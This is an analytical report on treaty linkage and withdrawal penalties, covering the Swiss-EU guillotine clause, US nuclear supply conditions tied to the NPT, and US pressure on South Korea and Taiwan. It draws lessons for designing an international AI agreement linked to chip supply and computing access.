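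| | Total output in 2035 | Output per person in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Ecoplan | 4.9% lower | 1.5% lower |
| BAK Basel | 7.1% lower | 3.9% lower |

The loss per person is much smaller because part of the total loss comes from Switzerland having a smaller population, as fewer workers would move there. Voters who support quotas want that smaller population, so the per-person figures better measure what they would expect to lose. These figures are averages, and a company that sells machinery to Germany would lose far more than one that serves local customers.

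Both firms modelled a lasting collapse of the agreements. In practice, the two sides would probably start negotiating replacements at once, which would reduce the cost of a collapse and so weaken the clause as a deterrent.

The EU would also lose. More than 1.5 million EU citizens live in Switzerland, compared with just under 450,000 Swiss nationals in the EU, according to a Commission proposal published by EU Monitor. Several hundred thousand people cross the border to work each day. But the EU is Switzerland's largest trading partner, while Switzerland is the EU's fourth largest. The EU could spread its losses over a far bigger economy, so the clause threatened Switzerland more, even though its terms were the same for both sides.

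### Two votes on ending free movement

In September 2020, a new People's Party initiative put the question to voters more directly. It would have given the government twelve months to negotiate an end to free movement and, if the talks failed, another 30 days to give notice. That notice would have triggered the guillotine clause, and the government made the loss of the other agreements a central argument against the initiative. Supporters replied that the EU had its own interest in the package and would negotiate. Voters rejected the initiative, with 61.7% against.

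The party tried again in 2026 with an initiative that would have required Switzerland to keep its population below 10 million until 2050, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Popular initiative* (2026) explains. About 9.1 million people lived in the country at the end of 2025. Above 9.5 million, the government would have had to restrict asylum and family reunification and seek exemptions from treaties that add to immigration. Above 10 million, Switzerland would have had to end those treaties, including the free movement agreement after two years.

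The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, warned that this would void the rest of Bilaterals I. It also thought a termination would call into question Switzerland's part in the Schengen and Dublin agreements on border controls and asylum. Those agreements are not among the seven that the clause covers, so the government expected political damage beyond the clause's own effects.

On 14 June 2026, 54.79% of Swiss voters rejected the initiative to cap the population at 10 million, on a turnout of 58.86% (Donmez, 2026, *Nearly 55% Swiss voters reject 10M population cap initiative*).

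| Vote | What the proposal required | Effect on the guillotine | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Quotas, and renegotiation within three years | None unless one side then gave notice | 50.3% |
| September 2020 | An end to free movement, by agreement or by notice | Notice after about 13 months if talks failed | 38.3% |
| June 2026 | A population limit, with an end to free movement if the country exceeded it | Notice at some later date, if at all | 45.2% |

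Support was highest when the proposal did not require an exit and lowest when the exit was close, as one would expect if the clause deterred voters. Official forecasts put the population at 10 million in the early 2040s, so voters in 2026 could expect the agreements to last at least another fifteen years. But three votes are a small sample, and other things changed between them. Britain left the EU after the first vote, and campaigners in 2026 used its departure as a warning.

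According to Vesti.bg's *Швейцария отхвърли на референдум ограничаването на населението до 10 милиона души* (2026), Urs Bieri of the polling firm GFS Bern said many people worried about population growth but feared the plan's side effects. Opponents had called it the "chaos initiative" from the start. Voters were concerned about relations with the EU and the labour market, including the supply of health and care workers. Many also felt that a small state should not take such a step in the current international climate. The year before, President Trump had imposed higher tariffs on Swiss goods than on those of any other European country.

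Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from Switzerland's population cap vote* (2026) cites polls in which a large majority wanted to keep the bilateral agreements. It adds that the EU now looks like a far more reliable partner than the United States or China, though this was not necessarily the case in 2014.

Only some of these motives depend on the guillotine clause. Hospitals, for example, would have lost recruits from the EU even if only free movement had ended and the other six agreements had stayed in force. To measure the clause's effect, pollsters would need to ask voters how they would have voted without it, and Bieri's remarks do not cover that. The clause probably added votes against both initiatives, but nobody can say whether it decided either result.

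### Penalties that left the package standing

While Swiss voters considered leaving the agreements, the EU was trying to change them. The agreements contain no general procedure for updating them as EU law changes, and disputes go to committees in which each side has a veto. In December 2012, EU governments declared that Switzerland would get no further access to the single market without a new institutional framework. Talks began in 2014 and produced a draft in November 2018. The Swiss government neither accepted nor rejected it. Trade unions feared that it would weaken Swiss wage protections, and the two sides also disagreed about state aid and residence rights.

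The EU first applied pressure through the stock market. EU law requires investment firms to trade many shares on an EU exchange or on a foreign one that the Commission recognises as equivalent. The Commission had recognised the Swiss exchanges only for short periods, and it let the recognition lapse at the end of June 2019. Switzerland responded with a countermeasure it had already prepared, barring exchanges in the EU from trading most Swiss shares. The EU requirement then no longer applied to those shares, so European investors could keep buying them in Zurich, and the exchange there suffered little harm.

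The EU's next measure, refusing to update the medical device chapter of its product recognition agreement with Switzerland, was more effective. New EU rules on medical devices began to apply on 26 May 2021, the same day the Swiss government ended the framework talks. Without the update, Swiss device makers lost their easy access to the EU market and had to appoint representatives there. The EU also denied Switzerland full participation in its next research programme, Horizon Europe.

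The medical-device case shows how the guillotine clause affects the EU's own choices. The product-recognition agreement is one of the seven, so if the EU had terminated it, the other six, including air transport and free movement, would have ended six months later. Instead, the EU left the text unchanged, which removed much of the agreement's value for the medical-device industry but kept the agreement in force.

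In all three cases the EU could penalise Switzerland by doing nothing, because recognition of the Swiss exchanges had an expiry date, the device rules needed an update and each research programme needs a new agreement. Inaction also favoured the penalty in the case of Cambodia's trade preferences.

Switzerland still abandoned the draft framework, almost two years after the first of these measures. The measures may have helped bring it back to negotiations, which the two sides reopened in March 2024. Once those talks had advanced, the EU readmitted Swiss researchers to Horizon Europe, with effect from 1 January 2025 (FDFA, *Package Switzerland-EU*). Switzerland also wanted new benefits, such as an electricity agreement, so its return doesn't show that the penalties alone were enough.

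### The new package

The EU and Switzerland signed a new set of agreements on 2 March 2026, and Switzerland has until 2028 to ratify them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Switzerland formalise new contours of their bilateral relations*. One part revises existing agreements and settles Switzerland's payments to the EU and its access to EU programmes. The other adds agreements on electricity, health and food safety.

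The FDFA's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement on the Free Movement of Persons* makes 21 changes to the agreement and its attachments but leaves the guillotine clause in Article 25 unchanged. The protocol also can take effect only when both sides have approved 13 other instruments, including rules on subsidies in air transport and Switzerland's participation in the EU's space agency.

The three new agreements are linked more loosely. They can take effect only if the first part does, according to an FDFA factsheet, but the Swiss government wants to submit each of them to parliament in a separate decree. Switzerland could therefore accept the first part and reject the electricity agreement. Ending the electricity or food safety agreement later would not automatically end the older agreements, or vice versa. Swiss critics had feared a "super-guillotine" that would join the old and new agreements,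 but the negotiators left it out.

The package also gives both sides milder ways to respond to a breach. An arbitral tribunal can hear the dispute. If the losing side does not comply, the other may take compensatory measures under the same agreement or another of the single-market agreements. These measures must be proportionate to the breach and can end when it does. They cannot start until three months after notification, and the tribunal can delay them further while it decides whether they are proportionate. This is still issue linkage, since Switzerland could lose benefits in another field over a dispute about free movement.

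A new Article 14a on immigration replaces the relief procedure that gave the EU a veto in 2014. If free movement causes serious economic or social difficulties, either side can ask the joint committee for help. If the committee has not acted after 60 days and the difficulties are economic, the side that asked can go to the tribunal, which must rule within six months of being formed. If the tribunal rules in its favour, that side may restrict free movement as far as strictly necessary. The other side may then rebalance its own obligations, but only within the free movement agreement.

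The two sides describe this procedure differently. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland and the EU* calls it a handbrake that Switzerland can pull "quickly and autonomously". An EU text, *Questions and answers on the broad package of measures to deepen*, presents it as a joint process and rules out any cap on free movement. Switzerland can start the procedure and reach the tribunal without EU consent, but it can restrict immigration under Article 14a only if the tribunal first finds that the difficulties are real and that free movement caused them.

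The package provides for regular updates to product recognition as EU law changes, according to the FDFA's *Content of the package Switzerland-EU (Bilaterals III)*. This should make it harder for the EU to repeat what it did with medical devices. The EU would give up some informal leverage in return for a formal procedure. Swiss voters are likely to decide on the package by 2028, and if they reject it, the 1999 agreements and their guillotine clause would stay in place.

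### Leverage, collapse and an AI agreement

Neither side has given notice under Article 25 in more than twenty-four years, partly because most Swiss employers want free movement for its own sake and a majority of voters might have kept it without any link to other agreements. The clause had its clearest effect on politicians after 2014. Parliament had a popular mandate for quotas but wrote a law that the EU could accept, because quotas would have put six other agreements at risk.

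The severity of the clause seems to have restrained the EU too. When Switzerland voted for quotas, and later when it walked out of negotiations, the EU chose penalties outside the guillotine. It might have done so anyway, since it has also been reluctant to suspend agreements with partners that had no such clause. But the guillotine did prevent the EU from ending a single agreement and keeping the rest.

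A guillotine clause linking an AI agreement to trade and chip supply would need smaller penalties alongside it. If country B stayed in the AI agreement but secretly trained a system larger than the limit allowed, the clause would not take effect until a party gave notice. Country A would have to either end all the linked agreements or find another response. The EU found other responses because Switzerland depended on benefits that needed regular renewal. Country A could do the same if it granted B chip export licences and access to foreign AI models for only a year at a time.

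Under Article 25, the benefits continue for six months after notice. If chip supply followed the same rule but the AI agreement had the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, B could keep receiving chips for two months after leaving the agreement, with no limit on how it used them. Drafters could avoid this by ending the chip supply on the day the withdrawal takes effect.

They could also borrow the idea behind Article 14a. A member of an AI agreement might want to leave because a state outside it had started a dangerous training run. If a tribunal could quickly allow members to temporarily exceed the agreement's limits, that member could respond to the threat without giving notice to leave, and the linked agreements would survive. Six months would be far too long to wait for such a ruling, given how fast a developer can build a data centre.

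The Swiss case is least useful for judging whether a guillotine clause would keep a great power in a treaty. Switzerland was the smaller partner, and its constitution gave voters, companies and universities years to argue about the consequences before anyone could act. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because its president decided to, with six months' notice. A leader who can withdraw that quickly may never face an organised campaign by those who would lose from the collapse. In the break-even calculation for joint collapse, this raises the chance of exit, while exit would still put the whole package at risk.

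## Nuclear supply agreements and withdrawal from the NPT

A government buying a reactor or reactor fuel abroad must normally accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. For most buyers, those safeguards rest on an agreement that lapses if the buyer leaves the NPT, so withdrawal can also end its nuclear imports. This link has been tested by harder cases than the Swiss guillotine clause, since North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and Iran is debating whether to leave.

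The supply conditions described here apply only to NPT members without recognised nuclear-weapon status, so they would not penalise the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France for leaving. The treaty recognises these five, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities.

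### How leaving the NPT stops nuclear trade

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for most safeguards agreements. Under this model, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT. Withdrawal from the NPT takes effect three months after notice, and the safeguards agreement then lapses automatically.

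The United States attached a commercial penalty to this lapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-242* (1978), tightened the country's Atomic Energy Act, partly to give other countries a reason to ratify the NPT. Congress also wanted the United States to be a reliable supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies.

Section 123 of the amended US Atomic Energy Act bars significant civilian nuclear trade with a country until the United States has concluded a cooperation agreement with it. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress, that such an agreement permits trade but doesn't guarantee it. Each export still needs its own licence or other authorisation.

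A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lists nine conditions for nuclear supply agreements, and three matter when a buyer leaves the NPT. Continued supply depends on IAEA safeguards covering all the buyer's peaceful nuclear activities. The United States may require the return of its material and equipment, and of any plutonium made with them, if the buyer tests a nuclear device or "terminates or abrogates" its safeguards agreement. The buyer must also keep everything it has received under safeguards while it holds it, even if the cooperation agreement ends.

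Section 129, part of the U.S. Code, bars anyone from exporting nuclear material, equipment or sensitive technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state once the president finds that the state has ended its safeguards, materially violated them or tested a nuclear device.

Suppose country B runs an American reactor and gives notice on 1 March that it is leaving the NPT. Its membership and its safeguards agreement both end on 1 June. From that day, B no longer meets the condition for continued supply, and the president can make the finding that stops all nuclear exports to B. The United States can also demand its fuel and equipment back. It could refuse new export licences even before 1 June, because it must first judge that each export is not "inimical to the common defense and security".

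| | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse of the safeguards agreement | Withdrawal from the NPT takes effect | Nobody | The IAEA loses its right to inspect under that agreement |
| Refusal of export licences | The buyer no longer has comprehensive safeguards | US licensing authorities, unless the president overrides them | No new shipments under US licences |
| Export ban under Section 129 | The buyer has ended its safeguards | The president | All US nuclear exports stop |
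| Right of return | The buyer ends its safeguards agreement | The US government | It may demand its material and equipment back |

Only the lapse of safeguards is fully automatic. Section 129 sets no deadline for the president's finding, and the president can waive the export ban if the ban would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger security. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to block the waiver. Until 2008, the act let the two houses block a waiver with a resolution that did not need the president's signature, although a 1983 Supreme Court ruling had put that method in doubt. Congress must now enact a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents of a waiver would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses to block one.

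None of these US provisions mentions NPT membership. A state could leave the treaty, sign a new agreement placing all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards, and still qualify for American supplies. Argentina and Brazil agreed to such safeguards in 1991, before either had joined the NPT. This makes sense for suppliers, because inspections matter more to them than whether the buyer belongs to the treaty.

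It could also lead to a legal dispute over the right of return. Country B could argue that it never terminated its safeguards agreement, and that the agreement lapsed because B left a different treaty. The United States would presumably answer that B caused the lapse by choosing to leave. A clause linking a chip agreement to an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by covering any end to inspections, whatever the cause.

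The duty to keep safeguards on past supplies is more useful here. If B shut inspectors out of its American reactor after 1 June, it would break its cooperation agreement with the United States. The United States could then act on that breach, even though B's exit from the NPT was lawful. Without a duty of this kind, the remaining members could lose the ability to monitor any of B's nuclear programme just as its government became free to build a weapon.

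### Return rights in different agreements

The 2009 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has fairly standard American terms. If the UAE terminates or materially violates its safeguards agreement, the United States can stop cooperating, end the agreement and require the return of what it supplied, though it must pay fair market value for anything it takes back. The UAE also promised to forgo enrichment, which raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Kerr and Nikitin note that some experts want to make this promise a condition of every agreement, but the Atomic Energy Act does not require it.

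India obtained easier terms in its 2008 agreement with the United States. A party that wants to end the agreement must give a year's notice and state its reasons, though it can stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail. Each side must consider whether the other acted because its security environment had changed. The United States can demand the return of what it supplied, but before removing anything it must pay compensation and consider the need to keep Indian reactors running. It also promised to support an Indian reserve of nuclear fuel to protect against interruptions in supply.

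Australia exports uranium but not power reactors. Its agreements typically let it suspend deliveries and demand corrective steps if a buyer ends or breaks its safeguards agreement. If the buyer doesn't take those steps within a reasonable time, Australia can require the return of its uranium at current prices. Fuel makers mix uranium from several countries, so in practice Australia tracks an equivalent quantity instead of the original atoms.

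Canada's dealings with India led it to set stricter terms for nuclear supply. Canada supplied a research reactor under a 1956 agreement in which India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India in 1976, but it had not secured a right to take back the reactor, which ran until 2010. From December 1976, Canada limited new nuclear cooperation to countries that had joined the NPT or accepted equivalent safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

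### What binds the suppliers

Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material concerned. This duty is binding but covers only that material, so a supplier could comply by exporting a reactor under safeguards even if the buyer ran other plants without inspection.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test, agreed in 1992 that non-nuclear-weapon states should have safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities before receiving major nuclear items. Its guidelines also call for suppliers to consult each other if a buyer ends or violates its safeguards, and possibly to halt supplies. But the guidelines are not a treaty, and each government carries them out through its own export laws.

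Russia interpreted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines loosely in 2001, when it shipped fuel to the Indian power plant at Tarapur. India did not have the comprehensive safeguards that the guidelines normally require, but Russia invoked an exception for urgent safety needs. Most other members of the group objected but could not stop the shipment.

In September 2009, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which encourages nuclear suppliers to require two terms from buyers. The first gives the supplier a right to the return of what it supplied if the buyer withdraws from or terminates its safeguards agreement, or if the IAEA finds the buyer in non-compliance. The second keeps safeguards on past supplies after the safeguards agreement ends. The resolution does not oblige suppliers to include either term. The Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal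 from the NPT "without delay", but any of its five permanent members can still veto a response.

The stronger duties therefore come from individual agreements and national laws. A buyer can choose a supplier that asks for less, and the United States has lost some of its power to set the terms. In an older report, the Congressional Research Service judged that the United States had limited influence over other suppliers because its nuclear industry had declined and key states were unwilling to accept further restrictions.

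### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, after the Soviet Union had promised it power reactors in return. The Soviet Union never delivered them. In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

North Korea's threat to withdraw from the NPT led the United States to offer it new benefits linked to membership. Under an agreement the two countries made in October 1994, North Korea was to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two large power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's view that states often use threats of withdrawal to obtain better terms.

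The arrangement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The consortium building the reactors stopped the oil shipments that December. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, counting the time that had already run on its 1993 notice towards the notice period. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

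When North Korea left the NPT, it had little nuclear trade to lose. It had built the reactor that made its plutonium and fueled it with uranium from its own mines, so no foreign supplier could cut off the fuel. The two promised reactors were years behind schedule, and after losing the oil, North Korea had good reason to doubt that anyone would finish them. The consortium suspended the work at the end of 2003 and abandoned the project in 2006.

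The oil shipments might have given North Korea a reason to stay in the NPT, but its partners had already stopped them to punish a suspected breach. A link that covers both breach and withdrawal can easily have this problem, unless the partners withhold only part of the benefit after a breach.

### Iran

Iran was still a party to the NPT in November 2026. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss leaving. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, later said that nobody had informed the ministry of a decision to withdraw and that Iran considered itself bound by its obligations, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

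Parliament has already prepared for Iran to leave the NPT. Mehr News Agency's *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board* reported in September that an urgent bill was awaiting the speaker's approval. Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, the lawmaker who raised it, said membership brought Iran only harm. According to Коммерсантъ's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said members could pass a law very quickly once the leadership had decided.

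Iran's dispute with the IAEA dates from June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran has since let inspectors periodically visit undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant, but not the bombed ones. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any Council action. Iran says it would accept inspections again as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

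If Iran left the NPT, the main supplies at risk would be Russian. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, supplies fuel for the reactor at Bushehr and is building two more there. Российская газета's *Лихачев* (2026) reports that 80 people were working on the new units in late September. By 13 November, 180 Russian specialists were at the site, and Rosatom planned to raise the number to 300 soon, according to Интерфакс's *Число российских специалистов на площадке АЭС "Бушер" нарастят до 300*. Rosatom had also reached agreements with Iran on small reactors and on another site for large ones.

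Russia would not have to stop all of this. The NPT requires it to ensure that safeguards apply to what it supplies, so it could keep fuelling Bushehr if Iran let inspectors return there under a separate agreement. That would conflict with the suppliers' guidelines, but Russia has interpreted those in its own way before. Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, says that Iran is extremely important for the company and that progress on the projects depends on the political, military and economic situation.

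Russia doesn't want Iran to leave the NPT, so it has a reason to threaten to cut off nuclear supplies. But it would lose a valued customer if it carried out the threat. Iran's leaders might reasonably expect Russia to find a way to keep the reactor running, much as Israel can expect a few EU governments to protect its trade preferences.

Even a complete cut-off of nuclear supplies would hurt Iran less than the size of the projects suggests. Bushehr generates only about 2% of the country's electricity, and the new reactors are years from completion. The Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into effect in 2025, although Russia and China dispute their validity. Iran has already suffered the air strikes that a government might fear as a consequence of leaving the NPT. The threat of losing the remaining supplies may deter a leadership that sees only a small advantage in withdrawal, but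 probably not one that has decided it needs a nuclear weapon to survive.

### The exemption for India

India never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The conditions that suppliers had adopted should have kept it from importing reactors or fuel. But the US Congress exempted nuclear cooperation with India from some requirements of the Atomic Energy Act in 2006, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to an exemption in September 2008 after strong American pressure.

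In return, India separated its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, placed 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent safeguards and reaffirmed its moratorium on testing. Supporters of the exemption argued that this put more Indian reactors under inspection than a continued embargo would have. They also pointed out that India had not passed its nuclear technology to other states. Critics replied that India had gained the main commercial benefit of NPT membership while keeping its weapons.

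A government thinking of leaving the NPT could take encouragement from India's exemption. Canada, whose reactor India had used to make a bomb, began shipping uranium to India again in 2015. But India waited 34 years between its first test and the exemption, and few states could offer suppliers as large a market or be as useful to the United States as a partner against China. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and did not get it. The exemption weakens the link between NPT membership and nuclear supply mainly for large countries that other powers want as partners, and a leading AI state would almost certainly be one of those.

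### Why return rights are hard to use

No supplier has taken back a working power reactor from an unwilling country. The reactor vessel weighs hundreds of tonnes, becomes radioactive in use and sits inside a thick concrete building. Used fuel has to cool under water, often for several years, before workers can load it into heavy shielded containers. The supplier would need the owner's cooperation throughout, and a government that wanted to keep the reactor could refuse.

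Cost is another obstacle to recovering nuclear supplies. Under the American agreements, the United States has to pay market value for whatever it recovers, which for a modern power plant could mean paying billions of dollars to the state it wants to punish. It would also need somewhere to put the used fuel. Removing the reactor would leave households and factories without electricity, and the supplier might get the blame.

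Holders of nuclear material sometimes agree to send it back. In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear deal with six major powers. It received natural uranium in exchange and expected relief from sanctions. A supplier's right to demand the return of its goods doesn't give it control of the reactor, but the right can still be useful if the holder refuses, because keeping the goods is then a breach, which gives other governments firmer legal grounds for their own penalties.

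Stopping deliveries of fresh fuel is much easier, but it takes effect slowly because a power reactor typically runs for one to two years between refuellings and its owner can keep a reserve. The delay leaves time for negotiation, but also for finding another supplier. After the 1978 act, the United States stopped fuelling the American-built plant at Tarapur because India refused comprehensive safeguards. France took over in 1982 with American consent, and China and Russia supplied fuel later, so India kept the plant running without accepting those safeguards.

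The threat weakens further as a state learns to make its own fuel. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in Tehran in 1967, and after the 1979 revolution Iran had to look elsewhere for fuel. Talks in 2009 on a new foreign supply failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to the level the reactor needed, and two years later it loaded the first fuel it had made itself. Suppliers that refused to sell the fuel had given Iran a justification for enrichment, which also brought it closer to a weapon.

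A state can enrich enough uranium for a bomb long before it can supply its own power plants with fuel. A reactor the size of Bushehr's uses more than 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, while a bomb needs only some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Once a state has enough enrichment capacity for a bomb, a fuel cut-off would still hurt its economy but could no longer prevent it from making one. The UAE gets about a quarter of its electricity from reactors and has given up enrichment, so it would lose far more from a cut-off and could do much less to replace the fuel. South Korea is similarly exposed and also relies on the United States for its defence.

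Chips and cloud computing would give a supplier some advantages that reactors don't. If country B's developers rent computing power from data centres in country A, A can cut them off within minutes. Chips already in B are easier to move than a reactor, but they are also easier to hide and can keep working for years without anything like fresh fuel. Most importantly, returning a trained model would achieve little, because B can copy the files before it hands over the hardware, and its engineers keep what they have learned. A right to demand the chips back could therefore reduce B's capacity to train its next system but would not remove the systems it already had. Country A would have more leverage if it rented out computing power instead of selling chips, provided it acted before B finished training.

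## Security guarantees as leverage over allies

A security guarantee is a promise by one state to defend another. The United States has made such promises to dozens of countries and has used some of them to discourage allies from building nuclear weapons. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb of its own and risks losing some of that protection if it tries to build one. It may therefore have more to lose than a country that only buys reactors or fuel.

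Governments rarely write into treaties that their protection depends on an ally not building nuclear weapons. The 1953 defence treaty between the United States and South Korea doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and either side can end it with a year's notice. American officials linked the two in private meetings, so the best evidence comes from declassified telegrams and memos.

### South Korea and the French plant

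In 1970, the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee objected strongly and began to doubt that the United States would defend his country if doing so conflicted with its wider interests. Soon afterwards he started a secret weapons programme, which Burr (2017) describes from declassified records in *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I*.

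To get plutonium, South Korea arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. American officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year if it ran without interruption, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, largely because Canada would not sell it a reactor otherwise. Officials in Washington feared that South Korea would build the plant while in the treaty and then leave once it had the plutonium.

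The first American threat was financial. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in July 1975 about a draft warning that the reprocessing plant could jeopardise a US Export-Import Bank loan for Kori-2, South Korea's second American reactor. They faulted the State Department for ignoring the deeper problem that South Korea wanted long-term nuclear guarantees the United States couldn't provide.

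In August, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger visited Park and mostly reassured him. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Memoranda of Conversations between James R. Schlesinger and Park Chung Hee* (1975), Schlesinger expected no basic change in American troop levels over the next five years. He also said that South Korea had avoided a very serious political problem in the United States by ratifying the NPT. Park promised to honour the treaty. Censors removed most of the nuclear discussion from the released record, so Schlesinger may have been blunter than it suggests.

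In September and again in October, South Korea refused to cancel the plant. Its acting foreign minister said the plant was for study and research, and complained that the United States had not objected when Japan bought a much larger one. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, replied that South Korea was risking the Kori-2 loan and future American support for its nuclear energy programme.

In November, two senior State Department officials asked Kissinger to increase the pressure (Habib and Lord, 1975, *Korean Reprocessing*). Under their plan, the United States would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in Kori-2 credits if South Korea went ahead. It would keep supplying fuel under existing contracts and would not end all private nuclear trade. The plan expressly excluded "threats to our political and security relationship".

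However, the same plan instructed American diplomats to tell South Korea that cancelling the plant was key to sustaining the overall relationship. Sneider's December instructions to see Park went slightly further. The State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975) told him to ask whether South Korea was prepared to risk both an offer of nuclear assistance and the two countries' "mutuality of interest". Park could take this as a reference to the alliance, but the instructions did not mention withdrawing troops.

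The United States also sought help from the other suppliers. Lord and Miller (1975), in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*, prepared a request for Canada to consider using its own reactor sales and credits as leverage. France only had to avoid rushing the contract. A French official had already said that reprocessing brought in little money and that France would accept a cancellation if South Korea paid the manufacturer's termination costs.

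By 14 January 1976, South Korea's deputy prime minister was telling Sneider that his government had come a long way toward reversing the purchase, according to the State Department's *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976). He asked the Americans not to push too fast and said his government still needed assurances about what they would do in return. South Korea soon gave up the plant and turned to nuclear research with the United States. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

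### How much the alliance mattered

South Korea faced several kinds of pressure at once, so it is unclear which of them led it to retreat. The threat to the reactor credits was the most explicit, and it was believable because congressional committees had warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant.

Congress also gave American diplomats a way to bring up the alliance without threatening it. In a 1975 memo published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials argued that the plant could seriously affect their ability to sustain domestic support for the security relationship. An official who said this to Park would be warning of a loss of protection that the administration might not be able to prevent. Park might have found this warning easier to believe than a threat, because he wouldn't have had to think that Ford or Kissinger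 wanted to withdraw the protection.

Some accounts give the alliance a larger role. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* states that the United States threatened to rupture the alliance. It draws on a 1978 CIA report that says Park ended the French talks to avoid friction with Washington. The clearest known threat came in May 1976, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the whole relationship if South Korea insisted on nuclear weapons. South Korea had already given up the plant by then, so the warning could only have affected its later decisions.

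The plant was also unusually easy to stop because South Korea had not begun to build it, the seller was willing to lose the contract, and Canada shared the American view. Habib and Lord thought that South Korea was partly bluffing and that it expected the United States to back down. They worried about French salesmen visiting Seoul because American leverage would shrink if South Korea could buy reactors elsewhere.

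South Korea remained interested in nuclear weapons. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from the country, and a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States offer the same "nuclear umbrella policy" it gave Japan, even though South Korea already had one, along with American nuclear weapons on its soil. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) uses the episode to show how quickly a planned withdrawal can make an ally doubt a promise that remains formally in force. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but South Korea continued to violate its safeguards into the early 1980s.

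### Taiwan after the defence treaty

Taiwan also began a secret weapons programme while under American protection. It had a Canadian research reactor similar to India's and was exploring reprocessing. In September 1976, under American pressure, its government promised not to reprocess used fuel. The United States made further demands in 1977, and Taiwan stopped the reactor for a time and gave up its reprocessing work.

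The United States then ended the defence treaty for reasons unrelated to Taiwan's nuclear programme. It recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, and the treaty lapsed at the start of 1980. Congress passed a law providing for arms sales to Taiwan, but the law does not commit the United States to defend the island.

In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, fled to the United States. He had been informing the CIA about continued weapons research. The United States demanded that Taiwan close the research reactor, and Taiwan did so that year.

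The formal guarantee can't have given the United States its leverage in 1988, because it no longer existed. Taiwan still depended on the United States for weapons, an export market and fuel for its American-designed power reactors. It also had good reason to hope that the United States would help if China attacked. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) uses the Taiwanese case to support the claim that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being punished. But Taiwan had already given in once and then resumed sensitive work. American pressure worked each time officials discovered such work, and in 1988 they needed an informer to discover it.

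### West Germany

West Germany promised in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the settlement that brought it into NATO. The promise still allowed joint production abroad, which West Germany discussed with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958 until Charles de Gaulle ended the project. Its leaders then sought a share in a NATO nuclear force and resisted a treaty that would permanently rule out a nuclear option.

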